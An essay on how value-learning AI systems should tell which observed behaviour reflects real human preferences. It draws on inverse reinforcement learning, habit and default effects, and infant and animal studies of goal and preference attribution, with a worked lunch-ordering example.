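# How value learners should decide which observed behaviour expresses a human preference

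## What value learners infer from behaviour, and which behaviour misleads them

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from evidence, much of it their behaviour. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) divides the task into two stages, first learning human values and then acting in accordance with them. Mistakes in the first stage carry over into the second, so a system with the authority to buy, book or plan for someone will keep acting on its misreading of what that person wants.

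The best-known method for the first stage is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and searches by trial and error for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, according to Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though economists had by then been working on nearly the same problem for over a decade. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

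Steinhardt and Evans describe how a computer can infer what a person wants from their behaviour. The programmer specifies the situations the person can be in, the actions open to them and what each action leads to, and gives every candidate reward function a starting probability. For each candidate, the computer calculates how likely someone with those wants would be to take the recorded actions. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of candidates that make those actions likely and lower that of the others.

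The step from wants to acts needs an assumption, because nobody ever observes a reward function directly. This assumption is the observation model. The most common one, as Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, note, is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options with exponentially higher probability but do not always choose the best:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

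Here *a* is an available option, P(a) is the probability that the person picks it, and U(a) is its utility, a number for how much the person wants it. exp is the exponential function. The denominator sums over all the options a′ so that the probabilities add up to one. β measures how closely choice follows utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the person chooses completely at random at β = 0 and always takes the best option as β grows towards infinity. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula for people who choose perfectly every time but respond to passing influences, such as mood, that the observer cannot see, so the randomness need not be error.

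### The lunch app

Consider an office whose staff order lunch through an app. The app offers soup or a sandwich at the same price. Over 20 working days one employee orders soup 19 times and the sandwich once. To find out how much more this person wants soup, divide the formula for soup by the formula for the sandwich. The denominators cancel, which leaves

P(soup) / P(sandwich) = exp(β[U(soup) − U(sandwich)])

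The observed ratio is 19 to 1. Setting β = 1 and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives a utility gap of ln 19, or about 2.9. If one euro is worth one unit of utility, the learner would expect the employee to choose the two lunches equally often if soup cost nearly three euros more.

The learner can infer only the difference between the utilities from the orders, since adding ten to both would leave every prediction the same. It also can't determine the size of that difference without knowing β. With β = 2, the same record yields a gap of about 1.5. But these limits concern only scale, and the learner would still be right that the employee likes soup better. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats each order as a fresh choice between soup and sandwich on their merits. Habits, scripts, defaults and malfunctions all break that assumption.

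### Habits, scripts, defaults and malfunctions

A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers because it brought a reward there before, without the person thinking about its present outcome. For example, someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday may take the road to work out of habit. Similarly, the employee may have started ordering soup in January, when it was good, and kept tapping the same button at the noon reminder after the kitchen changed the recipe. In that case, the figure of 2.9 applies at best to the soup served in January.

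Habits are too common for value learners to treat as a rare source of error. *How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) used ecological momentary assessment, which prompts people during the day to report what they are doing. Habit triggered two-thirds of daily behaviours, according to the University of Surrey's announcement, *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025). But 46% of behaviours were both habitual and in line with what the person intended, so a learner that discarded every habit would lose much behaviour that agrees with people's wishes.

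A script is a fixed sequence of words or acts that a social situation calls for. For example, a cashier asks whether the customer found everything, and the customer says yes, sometimes even when they couldn't find an item. Ordering the same dish as one's host is also a script. If the employee eats with a manager who orders first, and politeness calls for ordering the same dish, the 19 bowls of soup are evidence about the manager's taste, so the employee might still like soup more or less than the alternative.

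A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging*, changed one in a Dutch university cafeteria. Staff took the meat items out of the showcase, so that customers had to find them on a screen and ask. Before the change, vegetarian food made up 641 of the 1,245 lunch items sold in two weeks. Just after it, the count was 1,325 of 1,493, and ten weeks later 1,283 of 1,361. Put through the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, these sales give a utility gap in favour of vegetarian food of 0.06, then 2.1, then 2.8. It is hard to believe that tastes moved that far in 16 weeks. (The study had no comparison cafeteria, and the meat also became harder to see, so not all of the shift need come from customers accepting what was put in front of them.)

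A preset option in the lunch app can produce the same effect. Suppose soup is the preset, and the employee leaves it unchanged on 18 days without looking. On the other two days, the employee opens the menu and picks soup once and the sandwich once. The record still shows 19 to 1 for soup. The two real choices split evenly, which suggests a gap of zero, though two choices are very little evidence.

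Malfunction covers behaviour that departs from what the person was trying to do, such as slips, failed attempts and tics. Kaplan, Krasne and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, count a click on an advertisement as accidental when the user leaves the advertiser's page within three seconds. By that measure, about 4% of all clicks and about 6% of smartphone clicks were accidental. They attribute these accidents mainly to page designs that put clickable elements next to advertisements. They also compared two campaigns that ran in the same position on the same site. One drew 45.5% more clicks overall but only 6.1% more clicks followed by very short visits, so the accidental clicks had little to do with what the advertisement offered.

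Slips can push the lunch estimate in either direction. If the employee meant to press the sandwich button for nine of the 19 soups, the intended choices were ten and ten, and the gap is zero. If the single sandwich was the slip, the employee meant to have soup every day, and the formula gives no finite gap because the odds are 20 to 0.

### Why random noise is the wrong description

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but Laidlaw and Dragan point out that these are independent over time, so a wrong choice today carries no information about tomorrow's choice. They imagine someone who walks to work by route A four days running although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model that takes the walker's goal as given still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence. But people tend to repeat their choices, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited attention.

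A value learner is in a worse position than that model because it does not know the goal. Since it makes no allowance for repeated errors, it has to attribute the repetition to preference. An employee who was indifferent between the two lunches and chose afresh each day would order soup for at least 19 of a month's 20 lunches in only about one month in 50,000, so the learner almost rules out indifference. But because soup is the preset option, an indifferent employee who never changes the preset will reach that count every month.

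Collecting more orders makes the learner more confident in its wrong estimate. The employee with the preset soup has a true gap of zero. If the proportions of orders stay the same, the usual 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 5.0 after 20 days, from 2.3 to 3.6 after 200 days, and from 2.7 to 3.1 after 2,000 days. It narrows around 2.9 and never contains zero. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives a general result that covers this case. When none of the possibilities that a statistical model allows is true, growing data concentrate the probability on whichever of them best predicts the observations. That possibility can predict orders very well and still be wrong about what the person wants.

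Steinhardt and Evans show the effect in a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. They ran inverse reinforcement learning on her choices, assuming that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, this version assigned a very high probability to the task mattering little to her. A second version, which allowed that Alice might overweight immediate costs, never assigned such a high probability to that conclusion, given the same observations.

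*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model may predict the smoking well but fail to identify what the smoker values.

One repair is to estimate β from the data instead of fixing it at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people with common biases. Fitting β helped, but a tuned Boltzmann model could not always represent systematic bias. In the lunch app example, the record fixes β times the gap at 2.9. Because β is never negative, tuning it can change the strength of the employee's inferred preference for soup over sandwiches but cannot reverse it. Richer models of the person exist, but most still assume that the person's way of acting stays fixed over time, as *Learning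 the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. That assumption fits habits poorly because they form over weeks.

In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), some departures from rationality made preferences easier to infer, provided that the learner had a correct model of the departure. The large errors came from assuming Boltzmann rationality regardless, so irrationality itself may not be the main obstacle. For instance, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because a bigger one lies beyond its planning horizon, and a Boltzmann learner infers that the bigger one cannot be worth much more.

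Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a simulated user who learns by trial which of several options gives the most reward but misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. They proved that this user's choices follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user in a world with different rewards. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell the two apart better than chance, however many choices it sees. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), that behaviour alone cannot determine preferences. Intervention helped with a different bias. Some users discount bad news about an option they already believe is good. An observer can identify them by making that option fail many times in a row, because they keep choosing it. It is not yet known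 whether watching alone could identify them.

### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) use the term "inversion problem" for any case where a system's goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure, so someone has to infer the state from the behaviour. They compare this to sonar. To work out an object's distance from the time a sound takes to return to a submarine, one must know the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Behavioural data likewise require a psychological theory, but this is easier to overlook because behaviour looks as if anyone could interpret it.

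Their main example is a fictional smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods that the owner turns out to like. The owner also has a weakness for Doritos and has kept it in check by buying only a few small bags. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry starts ordering large bags, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry predicts eating very well, and another year of data would improve its predictions without bringing them any closer to what the owner wants. An audit of Facebook's feed found a real gap of this kind between what people do and what they want.

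The owner arguably does want the Doritos, at least while eating them. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition favours the choice to buy small bags over the choice to keep eating. That is a reasonable judgement, but it doesn't come from the eating data.

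Some acts are more automatic than others. Clicking on an article, for example, takes less thought than reading it to the end or commenting on it. When the two kinds of act suggest different preferences, the more automatic one is suspect. An act's automaticity is therefore a cue, meaning an observable feature of behaviour that helps an observer decide whether a goal lies behind it.

### Where further cues might come from

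People routinely infer one another's reasons from behaviour and circumstances alone. A colleague at the next table can often tell that the employee took the soup because the manager did. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites a 2009 proposal by Baker and colleagues that people understand others by Bayesian inference over a model of rational action, which is the same computation that value learners perform.

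Evans and colleagues found some direct evidence that people separate what someone did from what they wanted. They showed maps of an agent's walk to 120 people in two groups, all of whom had already seen the agent go to a vegetarian café on earlier occasions. On one group's map, the agent heads for the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and ends up inside it. On the other group's map, it reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. When asked to rate explanations, the first group rated giving in to temptation highest, above a plain preference for doughnuts, and the second group rated avoiding temptation highest. Because the agent was invented, the experiment doesn't show whether people make this distinction correctly.

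Adults can explain their judgements, but their explanations also reflect language and learned convention. Researchers study infants and animals to see what an observer can do without these. Since infants and animals cannot answer questions, researchers measure where they look and for how long. In a habituation experiment, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until its looking time falls. Researchers then show it two test events, one that fits the expectation under study and one that violates it. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for a set time, typically two seconds. Longer looking at the violation suggests that the infant expected something else.

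The design has to rule out the simpler explanation that the infant just likes a new picture. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which infants first watch a figure jump over a barrier to reach its goal. The experimenter then changes the barrier so that the old jump becomes needlessly roundabout. In one test event the figure takes a new, efficient path, and in the other it repeats the more familiar jump. Infants who look longer at the old jump are not responding to a new movement.

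Critics have long suspected that such results are noise, or side effects of brightness and motion. Kunin and colleagues pooled 76 studies covering 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones (a standardised effect of 0.29), and about 1.7 seconds longer at a visually new but expected event than at the last familiar one (0.24). Infants who had habituated more strongly responded more to visual novelty but not to unexpected events, which is evidence against a single visual cause. Still, a single looking-time experiment is modest evidence, because an effect of 0.29 is small for studies that average 25 infants each, and one of two checks for publication bias suggested that weak results were missing.

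Anticipatory gaze is a second measure. An eye tracker records where the viewer looks before an action finishes, such as whether the eyes reach a cup before the hand does. An early glance shows which outcome the viewer predicted, whereas looking time measures surprise after the action. Researchers also use both measures with apes and monkeys, because neither requires speech. A viewer may look early just from remembering where the hand went last time, so experimenters often move the object between trials.

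## Signs that something is an agent: self-starting motion and responsiveness

Psychologists call something an agent if it can start events itself instead of only passing on a push. Adults readily see agents. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle, and asked them to describe it. All but one person described the shapes as living beings, as Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues recount in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (2026). The shapes had no faces or limbs, so the impression came from how they moved.

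*When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reports that adults see a shape as alive when it starts moving, changes speed or changes direction while nothing is touching it. These movements suggest that the shape has its own source of energy, a property known as self-propulsion. A shape that keeps moving steadily in one direction, or turns because something hit it, usually doesn't seem alive.

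### Newborns and newly hatched chicks

Adults have had years to learn how living things move, so *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the sensitivity comes earlier, using 48 babies between 12 and 139 hours old. Each baby saw two moving objects at once, one of which kept a constant speed. When the other object sped up and then slowed down, 11 of 13 babies preferred to look at it, though it drew only 55% of their looking time. Babies showed no preference when the object only sped up, only slowed down, or slowed down before speeding up. With so few babies in each group, these null results are weak evidence that newborns ignore such changes. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that newborns prefer an object that starts from rest to one already moving when it appears.

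Newly hatched chicks allow a stricter test than babies because researchers can test them before they have seen anything else, whereas even a two-day-old baby has seen people move. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, showed these chicks objects that started moving on their own and objects that moved because something had touched them. The chicks preferred to be near the self-propelled ones. In another experiment, which Di Giorgio and colleagues describe, chicks preferred a ball that changed speed to one that did not, but the preference vanished when a screen hid the moment of change. The unexplained change itself seems to have attracted them.

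An infant can be attracted to a moving object without expecting it to pursue something. David Premack proposed in 1990 that infants who see a thing move by itself automatically take the movement as intentional. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* lists several experiments that count against this proposal, in which a simple self-started movement was neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to attribute a goal. Infants do draw other conclusions from self-started movement. Five-month-olds were surprised when a box reversed direction or stayed still after a blow if they had seen only a hand move it, but not if they had seen it move by itself.

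### Responsiveness and faces

In 1998, Johnson and colleagues proposed another trigger, contingent reactivity, which means responding to what others do, as in taking turns. But responsiveness may not be enough by itself either. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, describe an experiment in which infants attributed a goal to a faceless oval object only if it moved by itself, responded to others and turned towards its target, as if choosing. Beier and Carey (2013) found that when infants merely watch two other parties respond to each other, it also matters whether the exchange could be social.

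Adults need less evidence to see something as an agent. Pohl and colleagues showed people videos of simple robots that looked nothing like humans. In each of five experiments, one robot displayed a cue that the other lacked, such as learning from experience or adjusting to its surroundings. Each cue alone led people to attribute more of a self to the robot, along with most of the other mental qualities on the questionnaire. In an earlier study, changing a door's speed and path was enough to make people attribute intent to it.

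Faces and eyes attract newborns too, and an observer can recognise a face at once but has to watch for a while to see how something behaves. However, something doesn't have to look human for infants to attribute goals to it. In one experiment, infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a person and to a humanoid robot, but not to a box that moved by itself. Gergely Csibra repeated the box condition with one change, letting the box go round an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Infants then attributed a goal to the box as well.

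### The cue-based bootstrapping account

Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie's cue-based bootstrapping account explains how infants might learn to connect these cues. Infants are born sensitive to a few simple kinds of motion, which draw their attention to people and animals. By watching them, infants learn what else tends to accompany such motion, including faces, hands and actions that have visible results. Eventually one cue is enough to make them expect the others.

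Biro and Leslie's experiments with a wooden rod fit this account. Infants approaching 12 months attributed a goal to the rod if it moved by itself and had a noticeable effect on the toy it touched. Six-month-olds did so only if the rod also reached the toy in varied ways. In other experiments, infants who had seen goal-directed behaviour paired with a particular appearance could then attribute a goal from the appearance alone.

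The main rival account is that infants have an inborn system specifically for recognising living things. *I like the way you move* describes the question as still controversial. The newborn and chick preferences can't settle it because both accounts assume an inborn sensitivity to motion.

If infants do learn such associations, the associations can also mislead them. Biro and colleagues imagine a walker who mistakes something hanging on a tree for a twig until seeing it run into a hole in the trunk. A value learner is more likely to make the opposite mistake. If an account's owner placed nearly all its earlier orders, the learner may attribute the next one to the owner even when a program placed it.

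### A ball set moving by a collision

Biro and colleagues asked how closely infants tie goals to self-propulsion. In earlier work, 9- and 12-month-olds attributed a goal to an object that flew in from outside the screen, even though they could not see what had started it. Those infants might have assumed that the object had launched itself, so the new experiment showed what set the object in motion.

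Forty-two twelve-month-olds watched a yellow circle hit a red one, which immediately flew over a column and landed beside a large blue circle. The column's height varied, and the red circle always just cleared it. The experimenters then removed the column. Infants looked longer when the red circle followed its old curved path than when it took the straight path now open to it, although the yellow circle had hit it in both cases. They evidently took the blue circle to be the red circle's goal and expected it to go there directly. The difference was only narrowly significant, but it counts against the idea that infants never attribute goals to things that something else has pushed.

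A second experiment, with 83 infants of the same age, removed the clue from the changing column. The red circle now rolled straight to the blue one, as either an agent or an ordinary ball might. For half the infants, it moved as soon as the yellow circle touched it; for the others, it moved half a second later, which made it look self-propelled. All the infants then saw the red circle jump over a new column, bump into the column, and hop with no column there. Infants who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally long at all three events, while those who had seen the delay looked longer at the pointless hop than at the jump or the bump. Biro and colleagues conclude that self-propulsion makes infants more likely to see a goal in an ambiguous movement but does not indicate which goal it is.

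That conclusion is less secure. If the infants thought that the red circle was trying to reach the blue one, they should have been surprised when it bumped into the column, but they were not. Biro and colleagues suggest that the infants may also have considered a second goal, getting away from the yellow circle, but acknowledge thinking of this explanation afterwards. To support it, they report a correlation of 0.825 between two differences in looking time, hop minus jump and hop minus bump. But the hop time enters both differences, so they would correlate at 0.5 even if the three looking times were unrelated and equally variable.

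### Dogs, apes and marmosets

Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026), in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, tested 80 dogs, 20 with each of four actors. One was a woman who walked around the room, and the other three were small machines, either a remote-controlled car or a rolling robot. The interactive machine came when a person called it. The animate machine started, stopped and changed speed by itself. The ambiguous machine moved at a constant speed between two screens that hid its starts, stops and turns, so something behind them might have been pushing it.

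After this introduction, each dog watched its actor go to the same one of two objects, such as a watering can and a lamp, about ten times. The experimenters then swapped the objects' positions. When the actor set off again but had not yet turned, the dogs looked longer at the object it had visited before. They did so for all four actors, with no detectable difference between the groups. When the actor took its old route and so approached the other object, the dogs still looked longer at the one it had visited before.

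The experiment does not show that dogs expect goals even from lifeless things. During the ten visits, the ambiguous machine started from rest and turned with nothing touching it, and Gedai and colleagues acknowledge that the dogs may have come to see it as animate. No dog saw an actor that something else clearly pushed, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of animacy. The gaze data are also limited because dogs often looked at neither object. The ten visits might also have simply made one object more interesting to the dogs.

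Lonardo and colleagues had found a contrary result in 2024. They showed dogs videos of a hand or a mechanical claw reaching for one of two objects, and of a person or an inanimate actor approaching an object and kicking it. The dogs' anticipatory looks gave no sign that they expected either kind of actor to follow the object to its new place. Their pupils and the timing of their glances suggested that they expected the actor to return to the old location. Gedai and colleagues point out that the studies differed in several ways, including whether the dogs saw live actors or video and what the actor did on arrival. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, it remains uncertain whether dogs attribute goals at all.

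The evidence from primates is more consistent. Bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans anticipate the goals of human actions. Marmosets treat the actions of people, other marmosets and a monkey-like robot as goal-directed, but not the movements of inanimate objects. Since the robot resembled a monkey, these results do not show how much the marmosets' judgement depends on appearance and how much on motion.

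### Did the person produce the act?

A value learner has to decide which of a person's acts express a preference, and these cues only help identify agents. An employee who orders lunch is clearly an agent, but neither a face nor a self-started movement can show whether the employee chose Tuesday's soup. However, the work on self-propulsion also suggests asking whether the person or something outside them produced a particular act.

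Infants seem to make a similar distinction. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) found that three-month-olds attributed goals to a person's reaches but showed no sign of doing so when the person moved passively. Infants also look for outside causes of motion. According to *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022), they accept an object's motion while a hand stays in contact with it, because the hand explains the motion. When an object that has never moved by itself suddenly does, 10- and 12-month-olds infer a hidden cause.

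In the lunch app, the outside cause could be a recurring order, an autofilled form, a bot on the account, a colleague using the employee's unlocked phone, or someone jogging the employee's arm. The app's records can reveal many of these cases. An order that arrives at exactly 11:00:00 every day without anyone opening the app probably comes from a schedule, and so does an order placed while the employee is on holiday.

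Suppose a schedule placed 12 of the 19 soup orders, so the employee placed only eight orders by hand, seven for soup and one for the sandwich. With β = 1, the estimated utility gap falls from 2.9 to ln 7, or about 1.9. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.0 and no longer rules out indifference.

The learner should still take the schedule into account. If the employee set it up, they chose soup, perhaps more carefully than with any single tap. It makes sense to count this as one choice on the day they made it, rather than as 12 later ones. Any change to the schedule is a further choice. Similarly, if the employee asks a phone assistant for soup, the employee has chosen the meal even though the assistant places the order. The learner therefore has to trace an order back to the last decision the person made about it, rather than only check what pressed the button.

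Bots are harder to detect from behaviour because they can show the same cues as people. A bot may start by itself, respond to price changes and try another kitchen when the soup sells out. It may even be reasonable to say it pursues a goal, but the goal could belong to whoever wrote or configured it. Irregular timing is not a reliable sign of a person either, since a bot can randomise its timing and a person who responds to a noon reminder can be very regular. Login and device records are better evidence than the pattern of orders, though they can't identify a colleague who uses the employee's phone.

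Even perfect records of who placed each order would leave most of the misleading behaviour in the evidence. An employee who taps the soup button out of habit, or copies the manager's order out of politeness, did place the order, but it may not reflect what they prefer.

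## Choosing one option over others, and doing so consistently

If the sandwiches have run out and only soup is left, an employee who orders soup has not chosen it over anything else. A preference is a ranking, so an observer can learn about it only when someone takes one thing and leaves another. Psychologists have asked whether infants and children take into account what a person left and how consistently the person chooses.

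### Reaching for one of two toys

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Woodward habituated infants to a hand reaching for one of two toys, such as a ball next to a bear, and then swapped the toys' positions. In the test events, the hand either took a new path to grasp the ball or took the old path and grasped the bear. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants looked longer when the hand grasped the bear. They seem to have treated the earlier reaches as aimed at the ball rather than at a spot on the table. Gedai and colleagues' experiment with dogs used the same swap.

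The result does not show what the infants thought about the bear. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note that researchers understand much less about the form infants' representations of goals take. Someone who always takes the ball may want it or be avoiding the bear, and the reaches would be the same in either case.

A simpler explanation is that the infants associated the hand with the ball. If so, they should form the same association when the ball is the only toy present. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes this one-object condition as a control for this. Without a second toy, infants usually look about equally long at the two test events, so association alone can't explain Woodward's result.

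### When only one object is present

Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon first reported this in 2005. They showed infants of five and a half months a self-propelled box that approached the only object in the scene. When a second object appeared, the infants did not expect the box to keep going to the first. Later studies found the same result in infants between three and a half and twelve and a half months old, with both people and objects as agents. The result also held when a second object had been there all along but the agent could not perceive it.

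Luo and Baillargeon thought the infants were reasoning sensibly. In their view, the infants knew that the box was trying to reach the first object but had no information about which of the two objects it would prefer, so they made no prediction.

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, doubt that observers must know an agent's preferences before they can predict its next act. If they did, someone watching A chase B could not predict what A would do once C appeared, yet most people would expect A to keep chasing B. They propose that the infants never attributed a goal to the box, because going to the same place repeatedly is not enough evidence of one. In Woodward's experiment the hand also passed over another toy, and that selectivity may be what shows that the reach had a goal.

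To test this, they gave infants a different sign of a goal and still showed them only one object. Sixteen nine-month-olds watched a red block go round a wall to reach the object. Another 16 watched the block make the same detour with no wall. Then a second object appeared. The infants who had seen the wall looked for 10.8 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one. Those who had seen the unnecessary detour looked for 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, which is not a reliable difference.

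One objection is that infants might have counted the wall as a second object, which the block rejected. But another group, who saw a shorter wall, looked slightly longer when the block went to the old object, so a wall alone was not enough to produce the effect. The groups were small, but the result shows that infants can sometimes expect an agent to stick to its goal without having seen it compare the options.

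For a value learner, both accounts can be partly right. A person who walks round a building site to buy soup is evidently trying to get soup, and the learner can reasonably predict that they will do the same tomorrow. The walk does not show that they would refuse a sandwich if the shop sold one. Hernik and Southgate may well be right about what infants do, but the learner should still follow Luo and Baillargeon's caution and not rank two lunches when only one was on offer.

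### How well the reaching results replicate

Researchers have found Woodward's effect with pointing, poking and lifting as well as grasping, and with non-human agents. But two later projects give reasons for caution.

In 2012, Cannon and Woodward measured anticipatory gaze instead of looking time and found that eleven-month-olds looked ahead to the familiar toy in its new place. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to replicate this result in five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds. They began with a cartoon fish and changed the set-up step by step until the last experiment copied the original as closely as they could, with newly filmed videos because the old ones were not available. Across the five experiments, infants looked ahead 311 times to the place where the agent had gone before and 189 times to the object it had gone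 to. In the last experiment the counts were 66 and 44, and the infants were at chance when the researchers scored it by the original method.

This counts against the claim that one-year-olds use goals to predict a reach. It is weaker evidence against the 1998 result, because an infant might fail to predict that the hand will reach for the ball and still notice when it takes something else.

Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, revisited Woodward's 1998 task. They point out that the new toy always stood in the old place, so Woodward could not separate interest in the toy from interest in the path. They showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of old or new toy and old or new path. Looking times did not differ reliably between the toys. The infants tended to look first at the side they were used to, whichever toy was there.

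The researchers also recorded the infants' pupils, which widen with mental effort, and gave the recordings to seven teams to analyse separately. Two teams found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about the pattern. All seven teams analysed the same infants, so their results do not amount to seven failed replications. Thirty infants are also too few to rule out the modest effects usual in looking-time research, and the hand started between the toys instead of at one side. Still, it is uncomfortable that the effect did not appear when the toy and the path varied separately.

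I would not build a value learner on what nine-month-olds can do, and fortunately there is no need to.

 The case for recording what a person passed up rests on probability, and it holds whether or not infants appreciate it.

### Rare toys from a box

*Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010) provides the clearest demonstration. Three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet look into a box of toys and take out five red discs. The box held only red discs for one group of children, half red discs for a second, and 18% red discs for a third, with blue flowers making up the rest. The experimenter then put out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked which one the puppet liked. Each child did this twice with different toys, so a child who guessed would pick the kind of toy the puppet had taken 0.67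 times on average.

If Squirrel had no preference and drew at random, the chance of five discs in a row would be the share of discs in the box multiplied by itself five times:

| Share of target toys in the box | Chance of drawing five at random | Times children picked the target, out of two |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 1.67 |

A puppet that strongly prefers discs would take five of them almost every time. Taking five discs from the 18% box is therefore about 5,300 times as likely under a strong preference as under indifference, and taking five from the half-and-half box is 32 times as likely. These figures ignore the fact that each disc removed leaves fewer behind, which makes five discs slightly less likely under indifference. When the box holds only discs, the puppet would take five discs whether or not it preferred them, so an observer learns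 nothing about whether it prefers discs to flowers.

In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) fitted these answers with the same exponential formula that value learners use, counting every toy in the box as an option. The formula shows why scarcity matters. With β = 1, Squirrel has an even chance of taking five discs from the half-and-half box if a disc is worth 1.9 units of utility more than a flower. For the same chance with the 18% box, the gap has to be 3.4, because Squirrel has to pass over many more flowers.

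The children departed from the model only with the box of discs, where they picked the disc somewhat more often than it predicted, though not reliably more often than chance. Lucas and colleagues suggest that Squirrel could have taken nothing, so even those draws show some liking for discs. The model fit better when they added an unseen alternative. They predict that the children would stop favouring the disc if the experimenter made it clear that Squirrel had to take something.

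Younger children also responded to scarcity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes an experiment in which toddlers of 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box and play happily with them. The toddlers inferred that the adult preferred that kind when it made up 18% of the box, but not when it made up 82%, in which case five in a row would happen by chance more than a third of the time. Lucas and colleagues describe a study by Ma and Xu in which 16-month-olds saw someone take a boring toy six times. The children later offered that person a boring toy in 44% of cases if a larger number of exciting toys had also been available, and in 9% if the boring toy had been the only option.

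How strongly repeated choices indicate a preference depends on what an indifferent person would choose. Someone who doesn't care which toy they get can reasonably be expected to take discs and flowers in proportion to their numbers. But someone who doesn't care what they eat may order whatever is first on the menu. Ten orders of soup, listed first above ten other dishes, are therefore weaker evidence of a preference than ten discs taken from a box of mostly flowers.

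### How consistent a person has to be

Repetition makes an observer more certain that a preference exists, and consistency is evidence of how strong it is. Lucas and colleagues report an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had chosen B more often than A, 86% of the children judged that it liked A better.

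Their model leads to the same conclusion, but its prior makes very large utilities improbable, so it avoids the infinite gap that the plain formula gives when one option is chosen every time. For example, if the gap between two toys has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 2, the most probable gap is about 1.6 after one toy is chosen five times out of five, and 0.7 after it is chosen seven times out of ten. The same prior would also give a finite gap for the employee who chose soup on all 20 days.

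Infants seem to need more regularity. *Infants' Understanding of Preferences When Agents Make Inconsistent Choices* found that infants of eight and a half months inferred a preference when someone chose the same object three or four times in a row, but not when the choices split one to three.

Duh's *Infants' Reasoning About Others' Preferences* found that the order of an experimenter's choices affected whether 14-month-olds detected a preference. The experimenter chose the taller of two objects in three examples and the shorter in one. The infants detected the preference for taller objects only if the exception came after the three consistent choices. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found a similar order effect with puppets that helped or hindered others. Infants gave mixed evidence of telling the more helpful puppet from the less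 helpful one when the single act out of character came last of five, and no evidence when it came first. This is only indirect support, because the study concerned how infants evaluate others.

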